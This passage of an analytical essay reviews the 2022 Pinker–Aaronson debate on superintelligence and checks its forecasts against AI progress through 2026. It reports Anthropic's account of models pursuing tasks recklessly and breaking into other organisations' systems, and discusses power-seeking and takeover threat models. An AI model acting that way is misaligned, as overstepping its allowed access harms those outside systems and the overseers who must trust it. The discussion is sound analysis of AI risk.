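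Pinker is probably right that few companies would pay for an AI that wanted to be famous. But Aaronson's idea of superintelligence concerned what an AI could do, and customers could buy a program that writes, calculates and plans but has no human vanity. The vacuum cleaner is also a poor comparison in one respect. It has no market because a wall socket already provides cheap power, whereas the alternative to an AI that can do skilled work is paying skilled people. If a single model can learn many jobs, it may also be cheaper to build than a separate tool for each. At least one company, OpenAI, had made AGI its stated goal.

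### Retreat or clarification?

Each of Pinker's comparisons suggests a different objection, and each objection needs a different answer.

| Objection to superintelligence | Pinker's comparison | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| It contradicts itself | Square circle | A consistent description |
| The laws of nature forbid it | Perpetual motion machine | A good reason to think that no law stands in the way |
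| It isn't a single phenomenon | Superman's powers | One system that acquires many abilities together |
| It isn't worth building | Nuclear-powered vacuum cleaner | Customers or investors who will pay for it |

Several commenters tried to work out which of these Pinker believed. Ted first thought Pinker meant that no conceivable conversation with a machine could count as a sign of superintelligence. After the July essay, Ted thought Pinker had retreated to the much weaker claim that the laws of physics and the Earth's limited resources ruled out superintelligence. The vacuum-cleaner argument is weaker still, because it is consistent with engineers being able to build a superintelligence if they had a good enough reason to try.

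A commenter called Max mistook Aaronson's words for Pinker's and thought that Pinker had conceded entirely. Max quoted the statement that there is "no reason of physics or logic" why superintelligence could never exist, and asked where the disagreement was. In the comment he was reading, only the indented passage is Pinker's, and Aaronson wrote the rest. Pinker did say that nuclear vacuum cleaners were physically possible, but he never said outright that superintelligence was.

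Aaronson thought he and Pinker had made some progress in the July exchange. As he understood it, Pinker now agreed that there were things he would recognise as superintelligence, but predicted that they would never exist.

It was a clarification as far as Pinker's beliefs are concerned. He had already predicted in June that there would be no superintelligence, only better gadgets, and that prediction makes sense only if the word "superintelligence" means something. He therefore had to give up the literal claim that the word was meaningless, but his prediction didn't change.

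Pinker's argument did lose some force, however. He could ignore progress in AI if superintelligence were a contradiction in terms, because no progress could bring it closer. But if it is only difficult and unprofitable, every advance in AI and every large investment is evidence against his view.

Aaronson tried to remove the remaining verbal dispute by banning words such as "superintelligence" and inventing "zafflegak", a word for a future in which machines outperform people at every intellectual task on which people have ever been judged, and can quickly learn any new one. He asked Brian J, who had defended Pinker, whether this would be among the most momentous developments in history. Brian J agreed that it would be, even if no single machine could do all the tasks. But he wanted to know whether the tasks had anything in common besides being things humans do with their brains. If they didn't,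 he saw no reason to expect the machines to have powers beyond those tasks. He also thought that engineers with a false idea of what united the tasks would take much longer to build machines that could do them all.

### Pinker's later statements

Pinker still used the word "incoherent" after this exchange. In *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?* (2023), a Harvard Gazette interview from three months after ChatGPT's launch, he said AGI was incoherent in the way "a 'general machine' is incoherent". In the same answer he said being able to imagine superpowers doesn't make them physically realisable, and that we will "probably always" have devices that beat humans at some things and not at others. He was still combining claims about meaning, possibility and likelihood, and seems to have seen them as parts of one view.

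The comparison with a general machine works for physical labour, since no single device can fly, dig tunnels and knit, but it works badly for information, because a computer is a general machine for processing information. Pinker also told the Harvard Gazette that no AI could be an "everything-deducer", because its knowledge would be limited by what it could observe. That is true, but human knowledge has the same limit, so it is no reason to think AI can't surpass us.

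Pinker acknowledged that he wouldn't have guessed that a system trained on patterns in text could write the Gettysburg Address in the style of Donald Trump. He had also feared that ChatGPT would make part of his introductory psychology lectures obsolete. Then he asked it whether Mabel, who was alive at 9 a.m. and at 5 p.m., was alive at noon, and it replied that this was "not specified". He called such systems an "alien intelligence", able to do astonishing things but not in the way that people do.

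Pinker also discussed the subject by email with the political writer Richard Hanania, who later published the exchange. Hanania suggested that arguments about *g* had affected how people think about AI. Many objections to *g* are bad, so people who defend it may have got used to thinking of intelligence as something real that lies on a single scale for all species and even machines. This might explain why the idea of superintelligence comes easily to them, but it doesn't show that the idea is wrong.

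Walker brought Pinker together with a very different kind of sceptic, David Deutsch, in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. Deutsch, a physicist who helped to found the theory of quantum computing, believes that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he concludes that other minds could surpass ours in speed and memory but not in kind. Deutsch considers AGI a coherent goal because he thinks human intelligence is already as general as any intelligence can be. Pinker rejects the goal because he thinks no intelligence is general.

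### February 2020 and March 2020

Alexander and Marcus had put fairly similar probabilities on what AI would achieve by 2030, yet their views sounded very far apart. In his first response to Pinker, Aaronson explained this with two attitudes to the coronavirus. In "February 2020 mode", a serious person hears that something new will keep growing until it changes everything, finds this absurd and looks for the flaw in the argument. In "March 2020 mode", the same person decides that the simple extrapolation was right and asks why nobody prepared sooner. Aaronson said that the February attitude is often the better one, as it was with the Y2K bug and with many outbreaks that died out. But a single argument or example can push someone from one attitude to the other. He placed himself between the two, at about 26 February.

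The comparison works because an epidemic can grow so fast. If cases double every three days, 60 cases become about 61,000 in a month. One person may dismiss the 60 cases and another may panic at the 61,000 only a month later, although the virus has behaved the same way throughout.

Pinker objected to comparing an exponential increase in infections to an "exponential increase in intelligence in AI systems". People can count infections, and they know that the number grows because each patient infects several others. In his view, intelligence isn't a quantity, so there is nothing to extrapolate. In 2023 he still doubted that AI would improve exponentially, though he was sure it would improve.

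Pinker's objection doesn't quite answer Aaronson, who had compared people's reactions to new and fast-growing things, including the internet, and hadn't said that intelligence doubles like a case count. But anyone who moves into March 2020 mode has to extrapolate something. In 2022 the obvious candidates were the size of the models, which measures only what engineers put in, and the loss, which falls slowly and is a poor guide to particular abilities. The objection was therefore good at the time. It is now weaker for software, where the length of the tasks AI models can complete has grown roughly exponentially by METR's measure, but it still applies to abilities nobody has found a way to count.

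Aaronson thought the subject mattered even though the extrapolation might be wrong. He told a commenter that he was not at all confident that superintelligent AI was coming, since progress might stall, civilisation might collapse, or the problem might be as hard as the sceptics believed. But he thought that even a 20% chance of AI outperforming humans in nearly every field was more than enough reason to worry about it. To answer him on those terms, Pinker would have to show that superintelligence was very unlikely, which a comparison with vacuum cleaners can't do.

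## What does the dispute change about the dangers of AI?

Pinker cared about the meaning of "intelligence" partly because he thought a mistaken idea of it would make people prepare for the wrong dangers. In his June reply on Aaronson's blog, he said he was all for safety but doubted that so much brilliant work would make anyone safer if it treated intelligence as "a kind of wonder stuff that you can have in different amounts". He also wondered whether abstract theory of the kind Aaronson had just taken leave to work on would help with the actual dangers once someone had defined intelligence precisely.

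### Falls, fires and drownings

Pinker thought the idea of intelligence as "wonder stuff" encouraged two fears. One is that an intelligent tool will develop an "alpha-male lust for domination". In his view, humans often want power and status because natural selection gave them those goals, along with comfort, curiosity and the well-being of the people they love. He saw intelligence as a means of reaching goals that doesn't supply any itself. Someone who builds a translation program has no reason to make it want to rule the world.

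The other fear is that a machine with a single sweeping goal, such as curing cancer or making people happy, will reach it in a way nobody wanted. For example, it might end cancer by killing everyone who could get it. Pinker called such goals "preposterously generic". His definition of intelligence included balancing competing goals, which a machine pursuing only one goal wouldn't do.

But Pinker had also argued that a goal is neither intelligent nor unintelligent in itself, and that something has to build it into the system. If so, a machine's intelligence won't correct a badly chosen goal. If its designers forgot to include keeping patients alive, it would balance its other goals, perhaps very cleverly. People who worry about AI start from much the same premise, so the disagreement is mainly about whether anyone could build such a machine and would deploy it.

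Pinker thought the real dangers were more specific. A system designed to replace workers may cause mass unemployment, one designed to sort people may sort them unfairly, and criminals may exploit one designed to fool people. He expected as many other hazards as there are AI systems, and suspected that each would need its own combination of "policies and patches", as falls, fires and drownings do. Unemployment benefits, for example, would not help someone whom a program has wrongly refused a loan.

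This approach works best when the systems are separate. If a single model screens job applicants, writes software and gives medical advice, a flaw in its training could affect all three. Falls and fires are also common, so people have learned from them, and many building rules exist because earlier buildings burned down. We can't rely on trial and error for an accident that nobody would recover from. Pinker saw no reason to expect such an accident, but his comparison with fires doesn't show that he was right.

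### Extinction without malice

Aaronson replied in the comments that an AI could be extremely dangerous without any lust for domination. It would only need a different idea from ours of how the world should be, and the power to carry it out. Humans have driven at least 900 animal species extinct, he wrote, and wanting to dominate them played a part in only a minority of cases. More often the animals were in the way, or people didn't care enough to protect them.

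The comparison answers Pinker's point about motive, but it doesn't show that an AI would ever have as much power over us as we have over other animals.

John Lawrence Aspden, another commenter, suggested that a machine might seek power without valuing it, because almost any goal is easier to reach for someone who controls their surroundings. A completely selfless person who wanted to end world poverty would find it much easier as an unchallengeable dictator, even if they didn't care about being dictator.

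Aspden thought this applied to narrow goals too, such as finding out whether black or white wins at chess with perfect play. Chess has more than $10^{44}$ possible positions, so a computer checking a billion billion of them every second would need more than a billion billion years to check them all. A machine with this goal would seek vastly more computers, and Aspden expected humanity to try to stop it.

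As Pinker would insist, this depends on how the machine works. Aspden's argument applies only to a system that can make plans about the world outside the game and act on them. An ordinary chess program chooses only among chess moves, so it can't decide to seize a data centre. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, reported in September that in several incidents its models had pursued assigned tasks recklessly, even breaking into other organisations' systems. It reported no sign that the models had goals beyond those tasks. The harm fits Aaronson's view that a machine can be dangerous without wanting to dominate anyone, but the apparent lack of wider ambition is closer to what Pinker expected.

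### Who would set an open-ended goal?

Aaronson thought Pinker was unwilling to consider any AI that had a goal as broad as curing cancer and wide freedom to act on it. "The future is a long time," he wrote, and he asked how anyone could be confident that not even one organisation would ever release such a system. Suppose the chance of this is only 1% in any given year. The chance that it happens at least once in a century is then

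$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

The 1% figure is invented, and laws or better safeguards could lower the real one over time. But if many organisations can build such a system, it isn't enough for most of them to be sensible.

Mateus Araújo didn't think the example had to be hypothetical, because he expected some corporation to tell a powerful AI to make money. For concreteness, he named Facebook's research laboratory and the goal of raising the company's share price. Pinker later listed maximising profit among human goals when he doubted that anyone would gain by duplicating a whole human, but many customers would pay for a machine with that goal.

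Boaz Barak was closer to Pinker on this. He didn't expect anyone to soon hand a machine "the keys to everything" and ask it to make people happy. He thought people and machines would normally work together on specific tasks. This is a forecast about how people will choose to use AI, and a company that could save money by having the machine work alone might choose differently.

### Better than us at every narrow task

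Aaronson then supposed that Pinker was right and every AI would have a fairly narrow goal. His examples were proving the Riemann hypothesis, making a hit romantic comedy, and writing a popular book about cognitive science, full of jokes and pop-culture references like Pinker's own books. But he also supposed that, with enough training data, an AI would beat the best humans at any such goal.

Aaronson thought it would be new in human history for machines to outperform people at everything. They already outperform us at lifting and arithmetic, but we don't feel threatened because we keep the tasks that show our creativity. He compared these tasks to the innermost layers of an onion, and asked what would happen when machines had peeled away every layer. People could still hold chess tournaments, paint and prove theorems, but only as hobbies. They could also make decisions that were valuable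 mainly because people had made them for themselves. Aaronson preferred this to enslavement or annihilation, but said it would be like living in "a giant AI-run preschool or retirement home".

Barak doubted that it would change how most people see themselves. He pointed out that most have never heard of the mathematician Terence Tao, and that their self-worth doesn't depend on whether Tao is better than GPT-3 at proving theorems. A commenter called Alex added that most people already know that others are far cleverer than they are, and still enjoy learning, friendship and making music.

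This is a good answer to the worry about pride, but it doesn't deal with the loss of influence. People who can't do what Tao does still have some power because others need their work. They can refuse to do it, ask for more money or go elsewhere. They would lose much of that power if machines did every job better and more cheaply.

Aaronson described the loss of influence more sharply in his answer to Alex. He imagined people who never had to think or create, and only picked from menus that AIs had drawn up. The menus would cover everything from their work to their dinner to which joke to tell a friend, and every option would be better than anything they could have thought of. People would still make the final choice, but they would have little say in what the options were. A minister might ask one program for an economic policy and another to evaluate it, and be unable to judge either answer.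 Checking each program for its own hazards wouldn't solve this, because both could work exactly as their makers intended.

Aaronson also asked whether such a world could last, since the AIs would need values that made them willing to serve much less capable beings forever "without complaint". But a program that only writes romantic comedies has no reason to resent its audience, so the question makes sense only for systems with broader goals, which he had originally agreed to leave aside.

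He concluded that even narrow AIs would be reason enough to study how to make such systems follow something like Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, fictional rules that forbid robots from harming people and require robots to obey them.

### Why Aaronson joined OpenAI

A commenter called Leo sided with Pinker but still thought AI could do harm. He discussed an example from a book by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, in which a social network's algorithm, designed to get more clicks, ended up polarising voters. Leo blamed the company for releasing the algorithm without thinking it through. He feared that talk of superintelligence would distract people from the ordinary work of making companies check their products.

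Aaronson agreed completely that people should worry about how companies misuse AI in the near term. He said he had joined OpenAI because he could finally see "a line of continuity" between such problems and the long-term future of civilisation. He had kept AI safety at arm's length for 16 years because so much was unknown. GPT-3 and DALL-E weren't AGI, but researchers could test their ideas on them. Aaronson thought almost every field except pure mathematics needed to test ideas on real things to make progress.

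Aaronson gave two other reasons. The leading safety researcher Paul Christiano and others had begun to use ideas from computational complexity, Aaronson's field, and OpenAI had made him a very good offer.

One of Aaronson's later answers contains an example of the continuity he had in mind. A commenter called Miaglop observed that existing models took an input and produced an output, whereas talk of AI safety seemed to imply a system that ran continuously, and asked what such a system's input and goal would be. Aaronson replied that a program doesn't have to run continuously to be unsafe. Even one with no memory and no access to the outside world could be dangerous if it told anyone who asked how to build a nuclear or biological weapon. Pinker wanted people to address specific hazards like this one. But to prevent it, engineers have to make a model reliably refuse to do something it can do,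 and they would face the same problem with a much more powerful system.

The continuity between weaker and stronger models may be only partial. A method that makes a weak model refuse might fail on a model that is better at finding ways round it. Still, this reason for working on safety doesn't depend on a definition of superintelligence, so Pinker's complaint largely doesn't apply to it.

### Dangerous under any name

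The commenter Aryeh Englander thought the danger of AI did not depend on whether superintelligence was a coherent idea. In his view, a system that was as good as the best humans at planning, research, engineering and persuasion, and could also copy itself, would be dangerous whether or not people called it superintelligent.

The argument doesn't require a scale of intelligence, or a system that is better than the best humans at anything. The system could be very bad at poetry and childcare. Its ability to copy itself matters because a first-rate human engineer takes decades to train, while copies of software can double in number as fast as computers become available to run them, and ten doublings turn one engineer into 1,024.

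A defender of Pinker can answer that Englander assumes what is in dispute. Anyone can imagine a machine with several abilities, just as anyone can list Superman's powers. But if each ability needs its own mechanism, engineers may build a good planner, a good researcher and a good persuader without building a machine that is all three. By July, Pinker's main claim was that such a combination was unlikely, rather than that the words for it were meaningless, and Englander's argument gives no reason to think it is likely.

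Vanessa Kosoy, who has worked on the theory of general intelligence, argued in the comments that a system able to pursue any one goal would need much of what it takes to pursue others. Whatever its goal, the system has to build a useful model of the world from evidence and work backwards from the goal to a plan. The plan includes smaller goals, each of which needs its own plan. This is a good reason to expect planning, research and engineering abilities to go together, but a weaker one for persuasion, which also requires an understanding of people. Whether broad abilities come together in practice has to be tested, and language models' scores on different benchmarks do tend to rise together, despite large gaps.

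The combination also isn't necessary for serious harm. The commenter anon85 pointed out that if an AI were superhuman only at programming, someone could tell it to hack a country's banks and electricity grid. Ted Shelton made a similar point about a model that could fool most people most of the time, whose users could supply the goals. Pinker could accept both examples, because his own list included people exploiting a system designed to fool others, but they mean that a specific danger can still be enormous.

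### Patches or a ban?

The two views of the danger can lead to different policies. Araújo thought even the best outcome of safety research would leave humans as the pets of "benevolent gods", so he wanted to ban AI research. Aaronson objected that a ban would require a "horrific global surveillance regime", because AI needs only electricity, chips, computing time and ideas, not a rare material like uranium that inspectors could track. He asked whether other countries should go to war with China if it refused to stop.

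Araújo replied that chip factories are few, very expensive and hard to hide, so governments could control them as they control the supply of uranium. He admitted that the most powerful states would continue their own research, but preferred that to letting anyone with a billion dollars do it.

If Pinker was right, a ban would deprive people of useful gadgets to prevent something that would never happen. But his remedies might come too late if he was wrong, because he expected people to deal with each hazard separately, and a system like Englander's could produce many of them at once. Aaronson chose to work on making a good outcome more likely.

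## How have the forecasts made in the exchange fared?

Pinker and Aaronson argued mainly about ideas, but each also made claims about what AI could or would do. After more than four years, we can check most of those claims. Few included dates or probabilities, so several of the verdicts in this table need explaining.

| Who | Statement in June or July 2022 | Situation in late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
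| Pinker | No one uses GPT-3 for email, articles or legal briefs | People use its successors for all three | Out of date within months |
| Pinker | Larger models probably won't avoid the mistakes Marcus and Davis found | Newer models fixed some of the best-known examples, but models still make odd mistakes | Partly wrong |
| Pinker | AI is years if not decades from driving better than people | Driverless taxis do well in some cities, but not everywhere | Right about "years" |
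| Pinker | AI will bring better gadgets, not a general system | Single models do many kinds of written work, while cars have their own systems | Mixed |
| Pinker | Training on diseases and their cures won't cure cancer | Nobody has cured cancer this way | Right, but hard to get wrong |
| Aaronson | Waymo's cars are close to human safety | Waymo counts far fewer injury crashes than for human drivers | Right, within limits |
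| Aaronson | AI may soon make headway on olympiad mathematics | Gold-medal standard in 2025, perfect scores in 2026 | Right |
| Aaronson | By 2030 we will know whether language models can produce original proofs | AI has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis | Settled early |
| Aaronson | Imagine a click producing a paper worthy of the STOC conference | AI has produced results of that standard in barely readable papers | Largely met |
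| Aaronson | Imagine a click producing a prize-worthy novel | No AI-written novel is known to have won a major prize | Not met |

### Email, articles and legal briefs

In his June essay on Aaronson's blog, Pinker wrote that no one was using GPT-3 for such things "except to show how well the program can spoof one". This was already an exaggeration, because start-ups were selling programs built on GPT-3 that drafted emails and marketing copy. It became plainly untrue after OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited fake court cases generated by ChatGPT.

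The lawyers' mistake fits Pinker's explanation better than his observation. He thought GPT-3 was unsuited to such work because it extrapolated text and had no way to represent what a writer intended. A program that continues a legal brief in the usual style will produce citations that look right, whether or not the cases exist. People used such programs anyway, because a draft can save time even if someone has to check it. Pinker had underestimated how useful they could be, and he admitted in the same essay that his intuitions about what large neural networks could do had already proved wrong.

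### The old mistakes and the bets for 2030

Pinker said larger models would "perhaps" avoid the blunders that Marcus and Davis had collected, but he doubted it. Some of the best-known blunders, such as the sawn door and the deadly grape juice, no longer occurred by the time his essay appeared. However, Davis found much less improvement across the full set of questions.

A fair test would need new stories of the same kind, several attempts at each, and markers who didn't know which model had written which ending. The 157 existing stories have been public since 2020, along with comments on what went wrong, so a current model may have seen the answers in training.

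The abilities of AI models are so uneven that success with famous theorems can't replace such a test. Pinker was wrong if he expected models to keep failing on those particular examples, but the record so far supports him if he meant that larger models would keep making mistakes that few adults would make. His main argument never depended on such mistakes, since he had added that even a model that made none would not be approaching general intelligence.

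Aaronson noted at the time that Marcus and Alexander had made concrete bets about 2030. Those bets, including Alexander's forecast about embarrassing errors, aren't due yet. In July 2025, Alexander announced that he had won a separate bet with a reader about whether image generators would learn to draw complicated scenes correctly.

The disagreement over whether AGI needs a "paradigm shift" may be impossible to settle, because Marcus and Alexander did not agree in 2022 on what would count as one. Companies have since added reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which Marcus could call a change of method and Alexander could call an improvement to the old one.

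### Driving

Pinker's and Aaronson's forecasts came closest to clashing directly on driverless cars. Pinker wrote that he would have expected AI to surpass human drivers years earlier, but that this still appeared to be "years if not decades away". So he had been too optimistic about driving and too pessimistic about language. Aaronson replied that the best prototypes, such as those of Google's sister company Waymo, already seemed very nearly as safe as human drivers, at least for a taxi service in one city with detailed maps of every corner.

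Waymo now provides more than half a million rides a week. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. The figure comes from the company's own analysis, but the difference is large.

Aaronson had also imagined that driverless cars might soon cause a tenth as many deaths per mile as human drivers. A distance of 270 million miles is too short to test this. The United States has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance, and a rate ten times lower would mean about 0.3. With numbers this small, chance could easily hide a real difference or create a false one.

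He expected public fear and regulation to delay the adoption of self-driving cars even after they became safer than human drivers. His example was a fatal crash in which the AI mistook the pattern on a pedestrian's shirt for a green light. A commenter called Edmond thought such fear could be reasonable, since people may prefer a somewhat larger risk from human error to a smaller risk from incomprehensible machine error.

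Regulators ended up stepping in for a more ordinary reason. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026 after several had entered a stretch closed for construction and one had tried to drive around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and paused its freeway rides across the country. A human driver would rarely misread a row of police cars. Pinker had this kind of failure in mind when he called driving a "wicked" problem, and it can occur even in a car that is much safer on average.

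Both forecasts hold up, because Aaronson was talking about a taxi service in a mapped city and Pinker about driving in general. Edmond doubted that AI would soon manage the twisting country roads he used, where satellite navigation gave only rough directions, so success in a city doesn't prove him wrong.

### From the olympiad to a research paper

In July 2022 Aaronson doubted that even Pinker would confidently rule out language models soon making headway on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students. AI reached gold-medal standard three years later, and in July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest*.

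Only seven of the 666 human contestants matched them. A Ukrainian report, InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей* (2026), adds that five students earned full marks in 2025, but no AI did. The companies received the questions after the students had finished, and Xiaohongshu said the rules forbade human help.

Olympiad problems are hard, but contestants know that somebody has already solved them and that a solution of reasonable length exists. Researchers don't know this about the problems they work on. In *The QMA Singularity* (September 2025), Aaronson described the first of his papers in which AI had supplied a key step.

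Aaronson and his co-author Freek Witteveen were studying how reliably a quantum computer can check a proof from an untrustworthy source. Witteveen and Stacey Jeffery had recently found a way to reduce the chance of rejecting a correct proof to about $1/e^{e^n}$ for a problem of size $n$. When $n$ is 5, that is less than one in $10^{64}$. Aaronson and Witteveen wanted to prove that nobody could do better without looking inside the checking procedure.

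The proof involved a matrix $E(\theta)$, a table of numbers that change smoothly with a quantity $\theta$. Every such matrix has characteristic numbers called eigenvalues, here $\lambda_1, \lambda_2$ and so on. The difficulty for Aaronson and Witteveen was showing that the largest eigenvalue couldn't start near 0 and then stay extremely close to 1 for a long time.

GPT-5's first answer was confident and wrong. Aaronson explained how he knew, and after a few more rounds, within half an hour, it proposed looking at

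$$\mathrm{Tr}\left[(I - E(\theta))^{-1}\right] = \sum_{i} \frac{1}{1-\lambda_i(\theta)}$$

An eigenvalue of 0.9 contributes 10 to this sum, and an eigenvalue of 0.999999 contributes a million, so the sum shows how close the largest one is to 1. The sum is also a ratio of two fairly simple expressions in $\theta$, and mathematicians know enough about how abruptly such a ratio can change to complete the proof.

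Aaronson thought that he and Witteveen would have found the step themselves in a week or two. Commenters recognised the function from other areas of mathematics, and one thought that versions of it had very probably appeared in GPT-5's training text. Another suggested a simpler function. Even if GPT-5 was recalling a known idea, it had picked one that fitted an unfamiliar problem, which is much of what research involves. Reasoning models had helped Aaronson much less a year earlier. He still thought that AI almost certainly couldn't write a whole research paper that was correct and good.

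### The Riemann hypothesis

In the June comments Aaronson twice gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of what AI might one day prove. The conjecture, which Bernhard Riemann made in 1859, is about how regularly prime numbers occur. If each whole number $x$ had a $1/\ln x$ chance of being prime, we would expect about 78,630 primes below a million. The actual count is 78,498, about 130 fewer. The hypothesis implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the number we count up to, which for a million is 1,000. That limit is equivalent to Riemann's own statement, that the important zeros of the zeta function (points where it equals zero) all lie on a single line.

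In August 2026, Anthropic reported in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but had improved a known result about how many zeros lie on the line. By October, AI had proved that no zero lies more than 3/8 away from the line. Mathematicians had previously known only that every zero was less than 1/2 away. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof of the hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

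The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers confirmed it within a day. They checked that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, that the code runs without errors, that it proves exactly this statement, and that several independently written checkers accept the proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reported that a separate check of all 175,187 files also produced no errors.

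Few forecasters had expected this so soon. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that experienced forecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, which include Riemann's, by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof. Aaronson deserves credit for taking the possibility seriously in 2022, but not for the timing, because he never gave a date. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, writes that someone asked him at a dinner the evening before the announcement whether such a proof would take several more years, and he answered only that one could no longer be sure of such things.

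In June 2022 he made a more general forecast, that by the end of the decade we would know whether language models could produce original proofs and scientific hypotheses, reject absurd premises, avoid contradicting themselves and represent the outside world. The question about proofs now has a clear answer. The others are harder to settle, partly because there is no equivalent of the proof checker Lean for testing whether a model rejects absurd premises.

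A commenter called anon85 had made a riskier forecast in the same thread. Anon85 tentatively predicted that scaling up GPT's design wouldn't be enough to solve new problems in mathematics or programming, and that if it were, the world would "turn upside down in short order". Models descended from GPT-3 now solve both kinds of problem. But companies also changed how they trained these models, so their success doesn't show whether scaling alone would have been enough.

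### How much of the proof was Claude's?

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the result amazing but objected to giving AI all the credit. Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, had guided the work for months. Marcus argued that a system with general intelligence wouldn't have needed Alpöge.

Alpöge's guidance clearly mattered, though he said that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Other results needed much less help, and most of the several hundred that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt (Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Marcus is right that this proof needed an expert guide, but the need for one isn't a general limit on what AI can do in mathematics.

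Other critics think that nobody has yet proved the Riemann hypothesis in the full sense. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. Rubinstein has begun a guide for human readers, with the help of three AI systems. It is 265 pages long and reduces the hypothesis to 13 simpler statements that still need a readable proof. The lack of understanding is a real loss, because mathematicians wanted new ideas as much as the answer, and most had already assumed the hypothesis was true. But it doesn't affect Aaronson's forecast, which was about whether AI could find a proof.

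### A paper at the click of a button

In June 2022 Aaronson had also proposed a thought experiment, without saying when it might happen, in which each click of a button would make his sped-up community of thinkers produce another novel worthy of a Pulitzer Prize or another paper worthy of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. The last people with jobs would presumably be plumbers, nurses and others who deal with the physical world.

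AI has now produced results strong enough for any such conference. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, no efficient program can guarantee even slightly better approximations than a standard method does, unless P equals NP. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that his wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards a proof for as long as he had known her.

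On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI separately released proofs of another central conjecture, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in the late 1970s. It concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows $a, b$ and $c, d$, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. There are fast ways to calculate the determinant of a large table, but nobody has found one for the permanent. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that the new proofs rule out any method for the permanent whose number of additions and multiplications grows only as a fixed power of the table's size. A method could still need far fewer than the roughly $2^n$ steps that the best known one takes for a table with $n$ rows.

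These results are of the highest standard, but the papers presenting them are not. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper too badly written for anyone to read without AI help. Its citations were often irrelevant, and the claims she needed were scattered through the text, so she asked OpenAI's model Astra to put them together. A click can therefore produce a theorem worthy of STOC in a paper that a careful reviewer would not accept as it stands.

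The committee for STOC 2027 said that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. In response, it limited authors to five submissions each, made the submissions public and asked for a video in which an author explains the work. Authors may still use AI. The public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice as many as in previous years. That figure doesn't measure quality, but it suggests that explaining and judging papers has become harder relative to writing them.

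Getting answers from AI can also be expensive. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to another Millennium problem, which asks whether the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids can break down. The solution shows that they can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) put the computing cost at $15 million or more and noted that the solution built on an approach that two human mathematicians had pioneered.

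The novel is the part of the thought experiment that hasn't happened yet. No AI-written novel is known to have won a Pulitzer Prize or anything comparable. Prizes are an imperfect test, because judges may mark a book down if they know a machine wrote it, and authors may hide their use of AI. Aaronson's Jane Austen test, in which scholars don't know who wrote which novel, would be fairer. A likely reason AI lags at novels is that no program can check whether a novel is worth reading.

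### Half a trillion diseases

Pinker's remark that nobody would cure cancer by training a network on "half a trillion diseases and their cures" was a safe forecast, because no such training set exists. The World Health Organization's classification has about 17,000 diagnostic categories, and many of these conditions have no cure. Pinker's point was that deep learning had worked where there were vast numbers of examples to copy, and that many important problems don't come with examples.

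Progress in mathematics has weakened Pinker's argument that there are too few solved examples to train an AI to cure cancer. There aren't half a trillion famous conjectures with proofs to train Claude on either, but models were trained on easier problems whose answers a computer could check, and what they learned carried over to harder ones. In June 2022 Pinker had described the likely path to an AI physicist in similar terms, as training a network on billions of problems with their solutions and hoping it would absorb the patterns. With reinforcement learning, the model can find the solutions itself. This approach may still fail for cancer, because testing a treatment takes slow experiments and trials.

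### What a correct forecast can show

Aaronson had the better record on mathematics, but in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* he admitted that he had been wrong and that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, had been right about the greatest challenge of our lifetimes. In his own comparison with the pandemic, his view has plainly moved from late February 2020 into March. He no longer expects that anyone will ever need him to prove a theorem.

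But a successful forecast supports a theory only if the rival theory made the outcome less likely. Suppose you are undecided between the view that intelligence is one quantity and the view that it is a set of mechanisms. You think AI had a 20% chance of proving the Riemann hypothesis by 2026 on the first view, and 15% on the second. The proof should then raise your confidence in the first view from 50% to only 57%:

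$$\frac{0.20}{0.20 + 0.15} \approx 0.57$$

These figures are invented. Pinker's view gave no particular reason to expect AI to fail at mathematics, since he had always accepted that machines would surpass people at specific tasks, and a theorem-prover could be one of his gadgets. Similarly, he could be wrong about how many people would use GPT for their email and still be right about what intelligence is.

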